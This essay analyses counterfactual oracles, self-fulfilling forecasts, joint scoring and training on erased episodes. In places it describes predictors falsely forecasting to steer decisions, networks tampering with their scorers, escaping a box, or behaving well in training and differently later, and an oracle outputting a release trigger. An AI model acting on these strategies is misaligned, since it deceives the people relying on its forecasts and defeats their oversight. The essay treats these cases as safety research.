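Unlike the 1954 proofs that a correct public forecast exists, this argument doesn't require people's response to be a continuous function of the forecast. In the example of the bank that a regulator may rescue, the bank's risk is 0.05 if the regulator rescues it and 0.60 if not. The least fixed point is the pair {0.05, 0.60}, and the bank's risk will be one of those two numbers whatever the regulator does after reading it.

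### The startup example

Heitzig gives the startup this reaction to a single published number:

r(p) = p − (25/36)(3p + 1)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9).

The self-fulfilling forecasts are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. The baseline is 0.4. Vague reports unsettle the founder and pull the outcome back towards the baseline, so for a set with midpoint m and width w,

r(C) = (1 − 0.6w) r(m) + 0.6w × 0.4.

The least fixed point can be built up from the empty set. The empty report gives a reaction of 0.40, so the first set is {0.40}. Its subsets are the empty set and {0.40}, and publishing 0.40 leads to 0.31, so the second set is {0.40, 0.31}. This has four subsets, and the two new ones add 0.23 (the reaction to 0.31 alone) and 0.27 (the reaction to the pair). Heitzig continued the process by computer on a fine grid and found a minimal answer that covers everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus isolated points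 above that, including 0.27, 0.31 and 0.40.

The minimal answer includes 0.1 but neither 0.8 nor 0.9. Forecasts below 0.8 drift down to 0.1 and those above it drift up to 0.9, so a process that starts from the baseline of 0.4 never reaches the two higher values. Heitzig's even-handed alternative starts from the baseline and all the self-fulfilling numbers, and takes the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains them, which is the range from 0.10 to 0.90. If the oracle publishes that range, the startup's chance of success is about 0.41.

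Heitzig calls the choice between the two versions a real modelling decision. The oracle's designers make that choice, not the oracle, and it determines whether the founder hears about the futures in which her company probably succeeds. They at least make it only once, before anyone asks a question.

### From the baseline to an equilibrium

A set with holes is awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers an oracle that may report only intervals. He proves that the minimal answer then has a simple form under two conditions:

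- The reaction to single numbers, r(p), is continuous and never falls as p rises.
- The reaction to a set lies within the range of reactions to the individual numbers in it. Heitzig calls this "no overshoot".

Consider a sequence that starts with the baseline, in which each later number is the reaction to the one before it. Under these conditions the sequence settles on a self-fulfilling number, and the minimal interval runs from the baseline to that number.

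The startup example breaks the second condition. Publishing "between 0.95 and 1" gives a success probability of about 0.927, which is lower than publishing either 0.95 alone (0.933) or 1 alone (0.95). Heitzig writes that the example meets neither condition in full, but he seems to be wrong about the first, since his formula for single numbers is continuous and increasing. He also blames overshoot for the holes in the minimal answer, but the holes lie between 0.1 and 0.4, and by the same formula reactions to reports in that range never overshoot. The holes appear because the oracle may report sets with holes. If it may report only intervals, the minimal answer is 0.1 to 0.4, as the theorem would predict.

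The same method works for the earlier examples. The table assumes that reporting nothing has the same effect as erasing the answer, and that people who read a range of profits respond to its midpoint.

| Example | Erased value | Self-fulfilling forecasts | Minimal interval | Even-handed interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company | 10 | 17.5 | 10 to 17.5 | 10 to 17.5 |
| First bank | 0.05 | 0.05 and 0.99 | 0.05 only | 0.05 to 0.99 |
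| Bank with a possible rescue | 0.60 | None | 0.05 to 0.60 | 0.05 to 0.60 |
| Startup | 0.40 | 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.9 |

For the first bank, the minimal answer is the same as a counterfactual oracle's. The even-handed answer is that the risk is between 5% and 99%, which might well start the run. Heitzig would say that such a wide range shows that the outcome depends on what people read. That's fair, but the range doesn't help a depositor decide whether to withdraw her money.

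The larger difficulty is finding r(C). The oracle needs to predict how people would react to every report it might make, including reports that nobody has published. Only the report it actually makes is followed by an outcome, and Heitzig lists how to estimate reactions to the others as an open question. A counterfactual oracle doesn't need to predict any of these reactions.

### Is saying nothing the same as an erasure?

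If the no-information baseline equals the erased value, the two views are closer than they first appear. Heitzig's interval then starts at the number a counterfactual oracle would report and extends as far as publication could move the outcome.

Armstrong and O'Rourke treat an erased answer as equivalent to no answer. They describe the profit when the answer is erased as what the company would have made "had the Oracle said nothing". Their low-bandwidth oracle can give a blank answer. They say it would give the same answer as a counterfactual oracle to questions for which the best answer after a blank is also the best answer after a real reply.

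However, people who see a refusal may ask why it happened and can learn something from the reason, whereas after an erasure they learn only that a lottery number came up, or nothing at all if nobody else knew about the question. Depositors who know that the Scientist AI's guardrail withholds risky answers could reasonably take a missing forecast as a sign that their bank is fragile. Bengio and colleagues note that their guardrail assumes withholding is the cautious option.

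Near a threshold, a small difference between the two kinds of silence can greatly change the reported interval. The startup's reaction to single numbers provides an example, assuming that reactions to ranges never overshoot. If an unnoticed erasure leaves the startup with a 0.82 chance of success, the minimal interval is 0.82 to 0.90. If a visible refusal worries investors and lowers the chance to 0.78, the interval becomes 0.10 to 0.78. The baselines differ by only 0.04, but the first report is encouraging and the second includes near-certain failure.

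Erasures could help Heitzig's designers measure a baseline instead of guessing it. The designers would record what happens when a lottery blanks the report and everyone knows that the lottery is why it is blank. That baseline would suit an oracle that never refuses to answer for any other reason.

### Asking what each possible answer would do

The Scientist AI programme also aims for answers that hold once people have read them, but its final output is a single number. Its predictor estimates the probability of an event if the published answer is q, for many values of q. The predictor must treat q as imposed, so that q can change its estimates about the future but not about the past.

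Separate code then looks for an answer that the predictor would still endorse after publication:

q = Q(event, given that q is published).

If several values of q satisfy this, the code may select the one with the lowest predicted probability of harm. If none does, it can select the one that comes closest. Bengio and colleagues require these criteria to be explicit and open to audit.

For the first bank, the candidates are 0.05 and 0.99, and a rule that avoids harm picks 0.05. The choice is harder for the startup. If failure counts as harm, the code publishes 0.9. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences and picks the least committal answer about the future. If that means the forecast nearest to 50%, the code publishes 0.8.

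The rescue example has no self-fulfilling forecast. Among forecasts with two decimal places, 0.49 comes closest. The regulator stays away, the risk is 60%, and the forecast misses by 0.11. A forecast of 0.50 brings the rescue but misses by 0.45. Code that minimises the mismatch would therefore publish 0.49 and leave the bank in danger. The guardrail wouldn't prevent this, because the bank is no worse off than if the oracle had given no answer. A counterfactual oracle would answer 0.60, and the regulator would step in. Auditors could notice the problem and change the rule, but they would then be deciding whether accuracy or the bank's survival comes first.

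Heitzig proposes his least fixed point as a rule for this step because it leaves no choice open. The rule doesn't quite fit, because the code has to publish one answer and the rule produces a set.

Fornasiere and colleagues trace these hypothetical questions to Armstrong and O'Rourke, but "What if you answered q?" concerns a different world for each q, in which people read q, while erasure concerns a single world in which nobody reads the answer. The erased value may have no natural place among the replies. In the company example, the reply for each q is 7 + 0.6q, so the erased profit of 10 appears only as the profit that would follow a forecast of 5. The question about deleted output in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, from 2025, was much closer to erasure.

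The two kinds of answer also differ in the evidence available for them. Erased episodes show what happens when nobody reads the answer, but when people do read it, we observe the outcome only for the q they read. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up toy situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. Designers could also occasionally publish random forecasts. That would be harmless for many questions, but a random forecast of 0.99 for the first bank would cause a run.

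### Making predictors compete

Heitzig's search and the Scientist AI's code both rely on a long list of predictions, of which only one is ever tested. A predictor that chose its predictions to improve its score could exploit this. Suppose it falsely predicts that the first bank has a 60% chance of failing after any forecast below 0.5. The code then finds only one self-fulfilling answer, 0.99, and publishes it. The predictor's expected squared error is 0.0099 instead of 0.0475, and nobody discovers the false prediction because the code never publishes a forecast below 0.5. Bengio and colleagues rely on consequence-invariant training to avoid producing such a predictor, and Heitzig likewise wants no training signal to pass through the choice of answer.

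*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) removes the reward for this kind of lie. Two or more predictors each forecast the outcome of every action a decision-maker could take. She picks an action, and each predictor's score is its own proper score minus the average proper score of the others. If her choice makes the outcome easier to predict, all the proper scores rise together, so no predictor gains from having influenced her choice.

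Hudson gives the example of an intensive care unit whose patients have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. A lone predictor scored by squared error does best by claiming that extra care would make death even more likely. The unit then withholds the care, and the predictor has an expected error of 0.09 instead of the 0.16 it would have if it predicted honestly.

Now suppose there are two predictors, and the unit uses the more hopeful forecast for each action. If one predictor gives the accurate forecast of 20% and the other gives a false forecast of 95%, the patients get the care. The expected error is 0.16 for the accurate forecast and 0.7225 for the false one, so the first predictor gains 0.5625 and the other loses the same amount. If both give the false forecast, both score zero, and either could gain 0.5625 by switching to the accurate one.

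Hudson proves that honesty by all the predictors is an equilibrium, meaning that none of them can do better by changing only its own forecasts. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the action she would most prefer if she knew the truth, and the forecasts for that action are honest. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes, actions and predictors alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can achieve that result. The proofs assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities. In the basic version, a predictor loses nothing by lying mildly about an action the decision-maker doesn't take. She can discourage such lies by choosing at random among the actions she finds acceptable.

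Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, using a training method that directly trained networks to exploit their influence on decisions. Without joint scoring, the networks became good at predicting the chosen action but less accurate across all the actions, and the decision-maker's results levelled off early, whereas joint scoring improved accuracy on both measures and her results kept improving. Joint scoring also removed manipulation that networks had already learned. When the competitors were two slightly different forecasts from the same network, joint scoring did this faster and more completely than only removing the incentive to manipulate.

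This kind of competition protects against predictors that optimize only their scores. If two copies of the same network also optimized for high profits and always gave the same answers, they could both give a false answer without lowering either one's score, because their scores would still cancel out.

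## Whether training on erased episodes yields an oracle that gives this estimate

The erased value is a counterfactual oracle's best answer, but a trained network won't necessarily give it. The network learns from a limited number of scored cases, and very different rules for choosing answers can fit all of them. The designers need to know which rule their training will produce, and whether erased episodes eliminate more of these rules than other data would.

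### Asking a person by lottery

Paul Christiano arrived at a similar training scheme while working on how to supervise machines that decide too quickly for people to follow. Suppose a trading program buys any asset whose price it expects to rise. Eventually it will buy something that a person would have rejected on legal or ethical grounds, and nobody can list all those grounds in advance.

Christiano proposed putting a human in the "counterfactual loop". Whenever the program needs a judgment, it has a small chance, say 0.001%, of consulting a person, who can take days to reply. In every case, it predicts what the person would say if consulted and uses that prediction to decide. A program that makes 100 million decisions a day would consult people about roughly 1,000 of them. Christiano wanted to keep the probability above zero so that the people stay in practice and the program has real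 judgments to learn from.

Both this scheme and Armstrong and O'Rourke's design use a lottery to pick the few cases that supply a correct answer, and the system predicts what will happen if its case is picked. When a case is picked in this scheme, somebody looks at it, whereas in Armstrong and O'Rourke's design nobody looks at the answer.

*Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* compares this with the usual method of collecting labelled examples, training on them and deploying the result. The examples go out of date, and they may contain accidental patterns that don't hold in use. Christiano instead proposes choosing training cases unpredictably from all the cases the system handles in use, after it has answered them. Training and use then can't differ noticeably. If an oracle gives a certain kind of answer in 5% of the episodes that people read, it will also give it in about 5% of the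 erased ones.

This guarantee concerns how often answers are bad, so it is weak for rare failures. If an auditor checks 1,000 erased answers and finds nothing wrong, the true rate of bad answers could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. If 1 in 100 episodes is erased, people would have read 99,000 answers by then, and nearly 300 of them could be bad.

Christiano thought the scheme was more than most systems need, and doubted that researchers would ever have to use cryptographically secure randomness to pick training cases. He valued the scheme because it adds fairly little overhead and should still work for very powerful systems, where stale data and accidental patterns might otherwise become serious problems.

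### Counterfactual oracles as supervised learning

In 2019 Wei Dai restated Armstrong's design in machine-learning terms in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, partly to make its connection with Christiano's scheme easier to find. The restatement has four features:

- **Supervised training.** A simple program measures the distance between the answer and the correct value, so no person or complicated evaluator has to judge the answer.
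- **Independent labelling.** The correct value comes from a process that the answer can't affect, because the answer stays sealed until scoring.
- **Online learning.** The oracle keeps learning while it is in use and can adjust as the world changes.
- **Random selection.** A lottery held after the oracle answers decides which episodes it learns from.

Training on old records already provides a simple scorer and independent labels. Michaël Trazzi, who started a forum discussion of the design's problems, argued that the design amounted to training a model in a sandbox and then deploying it with fixed weights, which is not very original. Wei Dai replied that this description leaves out the problems Christiano was trying to solve. A model with fixed weights goes out of date, and its sandbox may differ from the world in ways nobody has noticed.

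### What old records can't teach

Suppose designers train two networks on company profits from the years before anyone had an oracle. One learns to estimate the profit a company would make if nobody read the answer, and the other learns to estimate the profit the company will actually make. Nobody read any forecasts in those years, so both networks correctly answer 10 for a company that made 10, and the designers can't tell from the records which network they have. Hudson lists this as one way a predictor could come to exploit its influence without anyone training it to. The predictor learns from history, and then someone deploys it where it detects that its answers affect the outcome.

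Erased episodes can distinguish the two networks, as Rubi and Johannes point out, because the oracle answers without knowing that its answer will stay hidden. If erasures happen 1 time in 100, the network that forecasts the actual profit is 99% sure that people will read its answer. A consistent forecast p then has to satisfy

p = 0.99(7 + 0.6p) + 0.01 × 10,

which gives about 17.3. In an erased episode the company makes 10, so this network has a squared error of about 53.5 and the other has none. Training therefore pushes the first network towards the erased value.

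That push exists only if reading the answer would have changed the outcome. Both networks make the same prediction about Halley's comet. They may also agree about the first bank, where 0.05 is both the erased value and a self-fulfilling forecast. A network that forecasts the actual outcome and happens to settle on 0.05 gets a perfect record on such banks, however many episodes the designers erase. The designers need erased episodes on questions like the company's to expose it, because there publishing the network's own answer would have moved the outcome away from the erased value.

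### The cost of a scored case

If each answer is erased with probability e, designers get one scored case for every 1/e questions on average, and they have to wait for each outcome. Suppose Alice asks 100 questions a day about share prices a month ahead, and 1 answer in 100 is erased. The oracle gets no feedback for the first month, then about one scored case a day, or roughly 335 by the end of the first year. At Christiano's rate of 0.001%, it would get one about every three years. Erasing 1 answer in 10 instead of 1 in 100 would give ten times as many cases, but Alice would lose a tenth of her answers.

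In the original design, the oracle also gets a reward of zero in every episode where people read its answer. Trazzi worried that a learner might learn the wrong thing from these zeros. They don't change which answer is best on average, but they can make it much harder to find. Suppose each episode has a 1 in 100 chance of being erased, and the score in erased episodes is 1 minus the squared error. A learner compares answers of 0.05 and 0.30 about banks like the first one by averaging the rewards each has earned. In erased episodes, 0.05 scores 0.0625 higher on average.

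If the learner ignores the episodes that people read, it needs about 4,700 episodes with each answer before the expected difference is twice its standard error. If it counts them as zeros, it needs about 177,000, because random variation in which episodes are erased is much larger than the difference between the answers. Scoring by negative squared error reduces this to about 6,200, since zero is then close to a typical score. Wei Dai suggested skipping the update after an episode that people read, which avoids the problem under any scoring rule.

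Trazzi's main concern was the period before the oracle has learned much. It tries answers more or less at random, people read most of them, and one could be K, the output that gets the oracle released. Suppose 1 random answer in a million is K, and the oracle must be scored on 1,000 erased episodes before it stops guessing. If 1 episode in 100 is erased, people read 99,000 guesses in that time, and the chance that at least one is K is about 9%. If half the episodes are erased, people read only 1,000 guesses, and the chance is 0.1%.

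Another participant thought the chance of producing such a message at random was infinitesimal, since nothing in training favours it. That seems right for long persuasive texts, though a shorter trigger would be more likely. Wei Dai proposed pre-training the oracle on old records until it is useful before starting the lottery. This avoids most of the random guessing, but the pre-trained network may have learned to forecast the actual outcome, and the erased episodes would then have to correct that.

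### Four simulated oracles

Armstrong compared four learning methods in a small simulation in 2019. On each turn an oracle publishes a number x between −5 and 5, and then observes a number y, which varies randomly around an average f(x) with standard deviation g(x). The expected loss is

(x − f(x))² + g(x)²,

so an oracle can reduce its loss by being accurate or by choosing an x that makes y less variable. The average is

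- f(x) = 2x + 2 for x up to −1,
- f(x) = x + 1 from −1 to 1,
- f(x) = −x²/2 + 19x/6 − 2/3 above 1.

The self-fulfilling answers are −2 and 4. At −2 the slope of f is 2, so repeated forecasts move away from it. At 4 the slope is about −0.83, so they settle there. The standard deviation is 0 up to x = −2.5, 1 from there to x = 1, and x above that. Armstrong also made one tiny region around 2.5 perfectly predictable, to represent an answer that hacks the set-up or tricks the reader.

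| Oracle | How it chooses its answer | Where it ends up | Expected loss there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deluded | Averages everything it has observed | 4 in 69.3% of runs, −5 in 30.7% | 16 or 9 |
| Low-bandwidth | Tries 11 whole numbers and keeps the best | −2 in 50.3% of runs, −3 in 49.7% | 1 |
| High-bandwidth | Tries 101 numbers and keeps the best | 2.5 | 0 |
| Counterfactual | Averages what it observes on erased turns | 1 | 1 if erased, 2 if read |

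Each run lasted 10,000 turns, and Armstrong ran the deluded and low-bandwidth oracles 1,000 times each. The deluded oracle ignores its own influence. If it starts below −2, its predictions follow the falling observations down to the edge of the range. Otherwise they drift up to 4. In both cases it does worse at the end than it did while learning. The high-bandwidth oracle finds the best legitimate answer, −2.5, with a loss of 0.25, but it also finds the hack and from then on publishes only that.

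Each turn, the counterfactual oracle has a 1-in-10 chance of erasure, which replaces the published number with 0. On those turns y averages 1, and the oracle's estimate quickly converges to 1. Armstrong gives its loss as (x − 1)², which falls to zero, but this leaves out the random variation in y, which adds 1 to the average loss whatever the oracle answers. When people read the answer of 1, y averages 2.

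The deluded and counterfactual oracles use the same averaging method and differ only in which data they average. However, the simulation doesn't show that a counterfactual oracle resists the hack, because an oracle that only takes averages never searches for one. The loss function does show this. If the high-bandwidth oracle searched its 101 numbers using losses from erased turns, answering 2.5 would have an expected loss of 3.25 and answering 1 would have a loss of 1, so it would choose 1. But Armstrong wrote each oracle's method into the program, whereas the designers of a neural network choose the loss and the data and then have to find out what the network has learned to do.

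### A sequence predictor with no reward

A counterfactual oracle can also be a plain sequence predictor, as Armstrong showed in reply to Christiano's question about whether the design needs a reward. The predictor receives a history of past observations and predictions and predicts the next observation, F. The designers add a marker to the history whenever an erasure happens. The predictor gives the best prediction of F for a history that ends in this marker, whether or not an erasure is about to happen.

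As in the original design, nothing may leak out of an erased turn. The prediction then has a straightforward meaning, whereas an ordinary sequence predictor has to find a number that stays correct after people read it. Without an explicit marker, a predictor with a causal model of the world can still condition on the erasure.

Armstrong suggests running the predictor with and without the marker to measure how far its predictions could influence the outcome. For the company, the two answers would be 10 and 17.5. But the difference can be small even when a prediction could have a large influence. For the first bank, the predictor might answer 0.05 both times, even though publishing 0.99 would cause a run. Running it without the marker also means running the kind of predictor that the design is meant to replace.

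Rubi and Johannes consider a version for generative models, such as language models, in which the input describes a counterfactual world and the model continues from there. They caution that this works only if the model generalises as desired. Training on real erased turns, each with its marker, would at least teach the model what the marker means.

### Networks that fit the data for different reasons

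Wei Dai originally wrote that an oracle can't tamper with its score if the scoring program only measures a distance. In the comments on Wei Dai's post, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner objected that the scorer is a physical machine, which the oracle's output can affect, and Wei Dai later had doubts. Making the machine hard to hack has the same problem as building a stronger box, because the designers are still running "a system that is looking for ways to hurt you".

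Another commenter replied that gradient descent doesn't train a network to do this. With squared error as the loss, each update depends on 2(o − F), the slope of the error when the network answers o and the recorded outcome is F. This slope doesn't account for how the answer might alter the machine. A network that tampered with the scorer and recorded a perfect score would receive no further correction, but something other than the gradient would have to produce that network first.

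The discussion then moved from the scorer to the network's own aims. The table uses the noiseless company example to show four aims a network could have learned. All four lead to the same answers in ordinary erased episodes.

| What the network minimises | Answer in an ordinary erased episode | What it does if it gets the chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its error, taking the outcome as beyond its influence | 10 | Still answers 10 |
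| Its true error, by any means | 10 | Changes the company's profit to match its answer |
| The error that the program records | 10 | Tampers with the program |
| Its total error over many episodes | 10 | Accepts a worse answer now to get easier questions later |

Wei Dai at first thought a network that minimises its true error would be enough, then realised that such a network might break out of its box and change the outcome. Designers want a network that disregards its influence even when it has some, much like a consequence-blind oracle. Wei Dai called this a rather unnatural kind of agent and wondered whether training could be made to find it. Training on erased episodes alone can't select for such a network, because a network with either aim gives the right answer if it never gets a chance to tamper.

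### Aims that reach beyond one episode

Some training methods favour networks that act to make success more likely in later episodes. A commenter on Wei Dai's post described one that keeps a network unchanged as long as it succeeds and randomises all its weights whenever it fails. Suppose 1 random network in 50 shapes the world so that it fails only once in 1,000 episodes, and the rest fail once in 10. The networks that shape the world last a hundred times longer on average, so they are in place about two-thirds of the time, even though each decision to keep or replace a network depends on only one episode.

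Ordinary gradient descent pushes a network away from accepting a larger error now to make later episodes easier. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger still found it plausible that networks that do this would emerge, since a network that optimizes across all its episodes might be simpler or easier to find than one that stops at an artificial boundary. Wei Dai thought this unlikely for a supervised oracle, because if some of the network's parameters control how far ahead it looks, and looking ahead reduces accuracy now, then training should keep reducing how far ahead it looks. This argument is convincing when looking ahead does reduce accuracy in erased episodes. But if the network never has an opportunity worth sacrificing accuracy for, looking ahead adds no error for training to correct.

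Methods that learn from rewards are riskier, even when designers set them to count only the current reward. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more now but lowers the next turn's reward by a full point, so agents trained to maximise only the current reward should defect. But in three of five runs, agents using Q-learning, which estimates the value of each move from past rewards, kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time.

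These agents usually repeated their last move, so most of their experience of cooperating came just after they had cooperated, when rewards were higher. They therefore credited the current move with the effect of the previous one. An oracle that learned the average reward for each answer could make the same mistake if its published answers affected later erased episodes. Wei Dai's supervised version avoids this error by comparing each answer directly with its outcome, which is a good reason to prefer it.

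Rubi and Johannes also see some reason to hope that training will favor honest reporting, because it is simpler. A network has to estimate probabilities whether it reports them honestly or looks for the report with the best expected score. Under a proper scoring rule, the two methods do equally well in training, and honest reporting takes fewer steps. But they add that a smart oracle could behave normally throughout training and differently once it had something to gain, if it treats its own choices as evidence about what its copies will do.

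### Self-fulfilling answers that a model works out for itself

In another forum exchange, one participant argued that designers can avoid self-fulfilling predictions by never training on a prediction that someone read before the outcome was known. Another replied that a superintelligent model could deduce that such predictions exist, even if its training included none.

A counterfactual oracle may be able to predict that announcing 0.99 would cause a bank run, but that answer still scores badly when erased, because nobody reads it. The ability to predict readers' reactions becomes dangerous only if the oracle optimizes for something besides its score on erased answers.

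The second participant described a stranger scenario, in which a model continuing a text takes into account the possibility that a hostile AI has already taken over, studied the model's weights and filled the solar system with copies of a continuation designed to corrupt the model. If so, that continuation is by far the most common one, so the model predicts it, processes its own output and becomes the hostile AI. The first participant found this far-fetched and thought other risks from AI agents were more pressing.

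Wei Dai lists a simpler, related problem. If an oracle expects a hostile government or AI to gain control of the source that supplies the outcomes, its best answer is whatever that party will record. Erasure doesn't help, because it hides the answer from readers without protecting the source. Asking only for numbers that a hard-to-corrupt source will soon report would reduce the danger.

### Evidence from experiments

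Hudson's simulation offers some evidence on whether it is enough to remove the training signal that rewards influence. With the signal in place, manipulation reinforced itself, because the less accurate a network's forecast for an action was, the more training pushed it to make sure nobody took that action. Removing the signal, as erasure does, reduced the manipulation, though by less than joint scoring did. This is encouraging, but the simulation was a toy world in which the networks had no scorer to attack and no future to plan for.

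Hudson also warns that economic competition could select for manipulative predictors even if gradient descent doesn't. For the company with an erased profit of 10, a counterfactual oracle's published forecast has a squared error of 9, while the self-fulfilling forecast of 17.5 has an error of zero. Customers who compare published records will therefore buy the self-fulfilling oracle. Many researchers outside AI safety would also regard the self-fulfilling oracle as the better model, since Kehrenberg and colleagues say their field aims to find models that do well on the data those models bring about.

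People can make a predictor look better without any training. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which 201 participants played five rounds of a game. In each round they took either one box or two, and an AI predicted their choice. The AI always predicted one box for some participants and two for the others. After each round, participants saw the prediction, their choice and the result. In the group where the AI always predicted two boxes, more participants took two as the rounds went on, so the AI became more accurate even though its prediction never changed. In the other group, choices and accuracy hardly changed.

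Engineers who selected predictors on this record would be rewarding a change in the participants. Hiding the prediction in a randomly chosen round would keep it from affecting the choice it is scored on. But seeing four predictions that they would take two boxes might still lead a participant to take two in the fifth round, even with that round's prediction hidden.

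## Whether the erased world is free of oracles and their influence

When a counterfactual oracle's answer is erased for training, people can still read other forecasts, and may look for one because the oracle's answer is missing. If those forecasts affect the outcome, the oracle learns to predict the outcome they influenced. Self-fulfilling answers can then return even if no oracle is optimizing for them.

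### Asking again after a blank

Armstrong and O'Rourke tell users not to put an erased question to another oracle, and the company example shows why. The company makes 10 if nobody reads a forecast and 7 + 0.6p after people read a forecast p. Suppose that whenever Alice's answer disappears, she asks a backup oracle, which has its own 1-in-100 chance of erasure. Call the two erasures E₁ and E₂. The backup oracle earns a score only if both answers disappear, so it answers

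E(F | E₁, E₂) = 10.

The main oracle earns a score whenever its own answer disappears. In 99 out of 100 of those cases, people go on to read the backup's answer of 10 and the company makes 13. The main oracle's best answer is therefore

E(F | E₁) = 0.99 × 13 + 0.01 × 10 = 12.97.

In 99% of episodes Alice reads the main oracle's answer, so she usually sees 12.97 when she wanted 10. The main oracle's record would look fine to an auditor, because 12.97 is the correct average for its erased episodes.

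The main oracle answers 14.76 if Alice is prepared to ask a second backup, and 15.85 if she is prepared to ask a third. As erasures become rarer, these answers get closer to the sequence 10, 13, 14.8, 15.88, in which each number after the first is the profit that results from publishing the previous one. The sequence approaches 17.5, the self-fulfilling forecast, as Heitzig's interval theorem predicts.

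The table gives the main oracle's answer for the earlier examples, with erasures 1 time in 100.

| Example | Alice never asks again | One backup | Two backups | Many backups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company | 10 | 12.97 | 14.76 | Approaches 17.5 |
| First bank | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Stays at 0.05 |
| Startup | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.23 | Approaches 0.10 |
| Bank with a possible rescue | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.59 | Keeps alternating |

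The rescue example is the most worrying. With one backup, the main oracle predicts that the backup's answer of 0.60 would prompt the regulator to step in, so it answers 0.06. In nearly every episode the regulator reads 0.06 and stays away, so the bank has a 60% chance of failing.

One forum participant doubted that a second question could do any harm, and gave the example of a person who will succeed unless an oracle tells her she will fail. Both oracles forecast success, and she succeeds. This works for the same reason as the first bank, where the erased value is already self-fulfilling. The participant also asked what Alice gains by asking again. With one backup, she goes without an answer 1 time in 10,000. She could get the same result by setting the original erasure probability to 1 in 10,000, and she would have just as many scored episodes in which nobody read a forecast.

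Rubi and Johannes think people will ask again anyway, perhaps by rephrasing a question or breaking it into parts, because they want answers to all their questions. The answer to one question can also reveal the answer to another. If the company pays a fifth of its profit in tax and an oracle forecasts a tax bill of 2, anyone can work out the missing profit forecast.

### Two firms with an oracle each

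The same problem arises if nobody ever asks twice. Suppose Alice's firm and Bob's firm each have a counterfactual oracle, with separate 1-in-100 draws, and both ask about the company. When Alice's answer disappears, people can almost always read Bob's. If the answers are x and y, then the best ones satisfy

x = 0.99(7 + 0.6y) + 0.01 × 10,

y = 0.99(7 + 0.6x) + 0.01 × 10.

In the only solution, both oracles answer about 17.3, and their answers approach 17.5 as erasures become rarer. Neither oracle gains anything from the effects of its own answer, and each correctly describes a world in which people read the other's answer.

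Rubi and Johannes illustrate this case with two oracles, at OpenAI and DeepMind, that forecast semiconductor prices. Each oracle revises its forecast to account for what the other will forecast, until they reach a self-fulfilling forecast or run out of computing power. The oracles therefore search for self-fulfilling forecasts, which erasure was supposed to make irrelevant.

They also say that two such oracles can settle only on self-fulfilling forecasts. This is true for the company, and whenever a higher forecast never lowers the outcome, but not in general. For the bank with a possible rescue, Alice's oracle can answer 0.60 while Bob's answers 0.06. If Alice's answer is erased, the regulator reads 0.06 and doesn't intervene, so the risk is 60%. If Bob's is erased, the regulator reads 0.60 and intervenes, so the risk is 6%. Each oracle is right about the episodes in which its own answer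 is erased, yet neither forecast is self-fulfilling. When neither answer is erased, the risk depends on which oracle the regulator believes.

The first bank now has two consistent answers as well. Both oracles can give 0.05, or both can give 0.98. In the second case, erasing either answer leaves the other to start a run, so each oracle's alarming forecast is accurate.

An oracle has a similar problem if it predicts what would happen in a world where it doesn't exist, instead of one where its answer is hidden. With two such oracles, each predicts how people will respond to an oracle that assumed it was the only one, and the answer is 13. With three oracles the answer is 14.8, and with four it is 15.88. Even a lone oracle might go through these steps if it infers from a question's importance that people would build a replacement to answer it.

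### Removing the other answers

A single draw that erases every oracle's answer to a question would solve the problem for the two firms. Alice's and Bob's oracles would then be scored only when neither forecast was available, and both would answer 10. Designers can train oracles this way because the shared erasures actually happen. If they kept separate draws and scored only the cases where every answer happened to be erased, they would get 1 scored case in 10,000 with two oracles and 1 in 10 billion with five.

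Within one firm, this is just Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule for several questions in one episode, but it is much harder to arrange between rivals. A commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* pointed out that oracles will learn from each other's answers if their makers don't coordinate their random draws. If a third firm stays out and publishes the self-fulfilling forecast of 17.5, people can read it during every blackout, and Alice's and Bob's oracles will learn to answer 17.5 too. The draw also has to cover later questions, because a new forecast in March would undo the erasure of January's forecasts of the annual profit. And depositors may be more alarmed when every forecast of a bank's health disappears for a day than when only one does.

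Alternatively, everyone can agree not to ask again after an erasure until the outcome is known. Alice then goes without 1 answer in 100, and on a question about next year's profit she may have to wait a year. Training works normally, since the oracle learns from whatever people actually do after an erasure. Lapses therefore affect its answers roughly in proportion to how often they happen. If Alice consults the backup after 1 erasure in 10, the main oracle answers 10.3. If she has to ask follow-up questions, she can make their answers more likely to be erased, as a forum participant suggested in a related discussion. A backup with an even chance of erasure would bring the main oracle's answer down from 12.97 to 11.5, but Alice would lose half of her follow-up answers.

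A commenter on Armstrong's paper asked why the oracle shouldn't also assume that nobody will read any of its future answers, which would let Alice ask again as often as she liked. Armstrong replied that the probability of all n answers being erased is the erasure probability raised to the power n, and that the oracle would base every answer on the behaviour of someone very frustrated at getting nothing but blanks. He thought it better to reduce repeat questions than to allow for them.

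Rubi and Johannes conclude that only a world where oracles can't exist is free of such interactions, and that nobody knows how to train for it. One reader suggested a world where oracles exist but nobody can read their predictions, as if a law of nature prevented it. People there would have no reason to build a replacement, and their world would be more like ours than one without oracles. Designers can't produce that world either, but a shared draw with no repeat questions comes fairly close for a single subject.

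### Text from an AI that nobody has built yet

Other forecasts contaminate the erased world only mildly compared with a hostile system that controls what happens there. The threat from such a system matters most if people ask the oracle for text. One forum proposal was to have people write a message at the end of an erased episode and to have the oracle predict it. A research team could use this to save time. Suppose 1 episode in 100 is erased. In that episode, the team works on a problem for a month and writes up the results. In the other 99, the team reads a prediction of that report on the first day.

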